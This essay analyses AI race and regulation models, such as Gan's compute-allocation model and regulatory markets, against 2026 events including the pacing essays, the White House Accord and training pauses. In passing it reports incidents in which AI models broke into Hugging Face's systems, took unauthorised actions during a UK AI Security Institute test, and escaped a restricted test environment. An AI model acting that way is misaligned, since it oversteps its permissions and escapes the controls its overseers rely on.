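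A race model explains little here, because a developer's payoff from signing hardly depends on who else signs. Suppose that signing a chapter saves a developer 3 in legal work. A developer that already does most of what the chapter requires might lose 1 by signing, so it signs, while one that would have to change its products might lose 5, so it refuses. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed and already had safety frameworks, and perhaps Meta, which refused and could not take back the model weights it had published. But it is easy to choose numbers that fit after the event. Researchers at rival companies were criticising xAI that same month for launching a model without a safety report, so a forecaster who relied on existing practices would hardly have predicted that xAI would sign only the safety chapter.

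Either method could also have missed xAI's choice to accept some chapters and reject others, because a payoff table or a printed list of decisions would probably have offered only "sign" and "refuse". A developer can accept or reject the three chapters in eight combinations.

### Endorsing a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of rival developers endorsed its direction within hours. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman backed pacing and said that shifting focus to safety would have downsides but be worth it.

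The endorsements committed no one to slowing down. Amodei had proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which concerns inspection. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that a month later Altman was still taking OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would struggle to get every developer to agree.

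OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed down before the essay appeared. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

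Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from July, in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. But the incidents prompted both the letter and the pauses, so the letter's separate effect can't be determined. At least one slowdown had a different cause. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyberattack capabilities, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

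Most race models leave out near misses. In these models, a disaster either ends the game or doesn't happen, and the players know the risk from the start. An analyst can add near misses by raising the risk after each one, and most of the models would then predict more caution. Anyone who had foreseen the incidents could reasonably have forecast the summer's pauses this way.

Pausing a training run is stronger evidence than an endorsement that a rival is really willing to slow down. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival is willing. If a willing company would endorse the idea 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent of the time, an endorsement raises the estimate only to 44 percent. If a willing company would pause an expensive training run 50 percent of the time and an unwilling one 10 percent of the time, a pause raises the estimate from 40 to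 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but the two endorsement rates must be close because an unwilling company loses so little by agreeing with an essay. A pause is weaker evidence if it follows an accident, since a company that cares only about its own systems would also stop to repair them.

### An accord that leaves speed alone

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in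 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary.

The Intelligence Rising games predate the accord by at least two years, and their players seldom agreed to slow down. The accord covers safety controls but doesn't limit speed, which fits that pattern well. It also fits the basic release game, in which no developer would choose to bind itself. Both methods would have suggested a weak agreement, so the accord doesn't help to choose between them.

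Gan predicts that a weak accord will not slow the race. Gan bases this on a model in which three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. When they race, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. The hazard comes partly from having a powerful AI system in use and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both sources of hazard.

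Delay therefore reduces the danger by letting companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but increases it by exposing them for longer to the models they already have. With Gan's numbers, the gain in knowledge matters more. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and the companies would not slow down even under a common rule.

The table shows how one more month of delay changes one company's expected payoff when all three are racing. It follows from Gan's formulas, in which future profits lose 3 percent of their value a year and a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent.

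| Effect of one month's delay | One company delays alone | All three delay |
|---|---|---|
| Less danger | +2.75% | +8.25% |
| Profits arrive later | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Worse odds of winning the prize | −2.5% | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+8%** |

If one of the three companies delays alone, it reduces only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total, and it improves its rivals' chances of winning. It gains nothing overall, so it doesn't slow down. If all three delay, the danger falls three times as much and their chances of winning don't change.

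Both parts of the problem are necessary to explain such a fast race. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, each company would cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.33 percent. If each still competed for the prize but counted all the danger its own research added, it would cut the share to 3.1 percent. Under a common rule the share would be 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. Capabilities would still advance, because the companies' computing power doubles every six months, and the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6. (It would fall to 4.1 percent if the companies also raised safety research to 25 percent of their computing power.)

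No government is likely to order companies to stop almost all capability research for nearly six years. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year. Under that rule, companies would spend 7.7 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

### How far the numbers can move

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, and changing them or the model's other inputs moves the results a long way.

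| Assumption | Takeoff when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Takeoff under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% | 69 months |
| Two companies | 28 months | 53% | 69 months |
| Four or five companies | 15 months | 81% | 69 months |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% | 69 months |
| 9 months at the baseline research share | 7 months | 77% | 63 months |
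| 36 months at the baseline research share | 39 months | 66% | 84 months |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 18 months | 25% | 48 months |

In every row, developers move more slowly under the common rule than in the race, and a forecaster can put some trust in that result. The length of the race is much less certain because it depends heavily on how much a head start matters.

Why companies race also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the companies in Gan's model would race at least as hard without a prize for arriving first, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but a reader who accepts similar numbers has reason to doubt that competition for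 the prize is the main cause of the race.

### What would count against Gan's prediction

The accord leaves each company free to choose how much capability research it does, so signing it does not change the figures for one month's delay. The audits might make companies spend more on safety, but Gan's model implies that this would also speed up the race. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, because the same speed would be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall, but only to about 54 percent.

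The clearest evidence against the model's prediction would be a lasting fall in the share of computing power that signatories devote to capability research, with no binding law or new accident to explain it. The evidence would be even stronger if safety spending rose at the same time. A delayed launch wouldn't count, because research can continue during the delay. A pause like those of the summer wouldn't count either, because those pauses followed accidents and came before the accord.

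The prediction's main weakness is that Gan's companies never have to wait for an auditor. If an unfinished audit delays a real training run by a month, the accord will have slowed development even though nobody's incentives have changed. The effect would be modest, but it would contradict the prediction as stated.

Nobody outside the companies can currently check any of this, because the companies don't publish how they divide their computing power and the accord doesn't require them to publish audit results. Launch dates are a poor substitute, since a model launched in October 2026 was largely trained before the signing. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle report the division of computing power each quarter, and a year of those figures would probably be enough to resolve the question.

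### Paying private regulators to catch unsafe firms

The accord's outside auditors resemble a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every developer must hire one. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how the government should pay these regulators. In their extension of Han and colleagues' race model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and developers see its choice before deciding how safely to work.

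Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch undermines the market. The table uses invented payments to show why. Good tools cost the regulator 1 and detect 60 percent of unsafe work, while a regulator without them detects nothing. Under a bounty, the government pays the regulator 3 for each developer it catches doing unsafe work. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays 3 for every developer except those whose unsafe work the regulator missed. The government is assumed to discover every miss.

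| Regulator's earnings | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers work safely only if the tools are good | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers always work unsafely | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

A bounty rewards a regulator for catching unsafe developers. If the regulator's tools are good enough to deter unsafe work, it catches nobody and loses the money it spent on them. It therefore does better without the tools, and developers then work unsafely. The bounty covers the cost of good tools only if developers work unsafely despite them. The vigilant incentive also rewards the regulator when its tools deter unsafe work, so the regulator invests in them.

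A regulator can deter unsafe work without catching every unsafe developer. In Han and colleagues' short race for a large prize, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If the regulator stops the developers it catches and the risk of a setback is 60 percent, safe work spreads once the regulator catches about a quarter of unsafe developers. To deter unsafe work at every risk above one third, where safety is better for both developers, it has to catch about 46 percent. If it catches more, it also deters some risks that the developers would have been better off taking. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against very generous payments, except where an accident would do great harm to outsiders, as it could with frontier AI.

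A government that hires private regulators has to find out what they missed, even though its own lack of expertise is a main reason for hiring them. It can wait for complaints about faulty products, but if the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened, it might go on paying careless regulators for years.

Bova and colleagues wrote three years before the accord, but their model implies that it will deter little unsafe work. In the model, the regulator deters unsafe work by slowing down the developers it catches. The accord has no penalties, so a developer whose auditor finds unsafe work can carry on at the same speed. An auditor could still have an effect by embarrassing the company or persuading its board. A role-play that includes an auditor and a board committee might show how often that happens.

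### Lawsuits and lobbying

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that had signed the European code as xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

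None of the race models includes a customer who can sue the companies for cooperating. This risk can be added to the version of the release game with a race to the top, where each developer gets 3 if both test and one that breaks away gets 2. If an agreement to test brings an expected legal cost of more than 1, a developer would rather release early than keep the agreement. Testing without an agreement carries no such cost, so a careful developer has a reason to slow down alone, announce it and hope that others follow. The companies have behaved much like this since the summer, but nobody predicted it on these grounds, and they might have done the same without any antitrust law. A company that never wanted to slow down can also use the law as an excuse.

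Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. The accord carries some of the same legal risk, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

Companies also try to change the rules they compete under. In Gan's model, each company's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the payoff is still about a fifth higher. A company that races as hard as it can therefore has good reason to ask the government to restrain everyone, itself included. Years before Gan's model, companies in the Intelligence Rising role-play games stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. This looks like hypocrisy, but a sincere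 company caught in Gan's race would do the same.

What a company lobbies for is better evidence of its aims than the fact that it lobbies. A company that wants a common rule should ask for a binding one that covers the speed of development, while a company that wants only the appearance of regulation should ask for a weak law that displaces stricter ones. Anthropic has given evidence of both aims. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

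By the end of November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation with speed limits. He wanted it to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he wanted developers to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The change may show that critics can move a developer's position within weeks, or that the leaked draft never represented that position well.

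OpenAI's position also changed. In June it said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, while Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July nearly every large technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign, according to The AI Daily Brief.

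In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases come late, leave much of the research private, and can be read by foreign rivals, so the letter's signatories would not have produced this result. Still, the model means a forecaster can't simply count support for open source as support for racing.

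### Anthropic's delay and its rivals

Amodei announced Anthropic's pretraining delay on 30 November. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If so, the delay differs from the summer's pauses and is better evidence of willingness to pace development.

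People disagree about how significant the six-week training delay is. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, since six weeks is a long time for a company's sales, but smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

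The delay does little to refute Gan's model, in which no company gains by slowing down alone, because by Gan's formulas the company loses almost nothing. If it finished the takeoff six weeks after its rivals, its chance of the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about 4 percent, but the lower danger would make up for nearly all of that. Even a year's delay would reduce its payoff by only about 6 percent overall, and a company that weighed the danger a quarter more heavily than Gan's companies do would neither gain nor lose. The model therefore explains why no company has to slow down, but it gives no strong reason why a company with slightly unusual aims wouldn't.

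OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended competition but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a central part of the proposal a week earlier, so it was probably not a reaction to Anthropic's announcement.

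OpenAI also pointed to its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. No rival had publicly matched Anthropic's new delay by 5 December, but five days is too short to conclude anything.

Events in 2026 only partly support the role-play finding that companies talk about safety to governments and neglect it internally. Companies did talk about safety, and there was an accord that did not limit the speed of development. But OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped valuable training runs, and Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the summer's incidents. The role-players may have been too cynical about companies, or the real companies may not yet be close enough to what they are competing for to make the comparison fair.

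The coming months offer a better test, because two accounts of competition now lead to different predictions about rivals. Amodei's race to the top implies that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices. In Gan's baseline, they don't respond to a small delay at all. This forecast is fragile, since rivals would slow down if the prize were somewhat larger and speed up if it were smaller. Even if one company cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. If OpenAI, Google or Meta adopts a waiting period like Anthropic's with no new law and no new accident, Amodei's prediction will have been more accurate.
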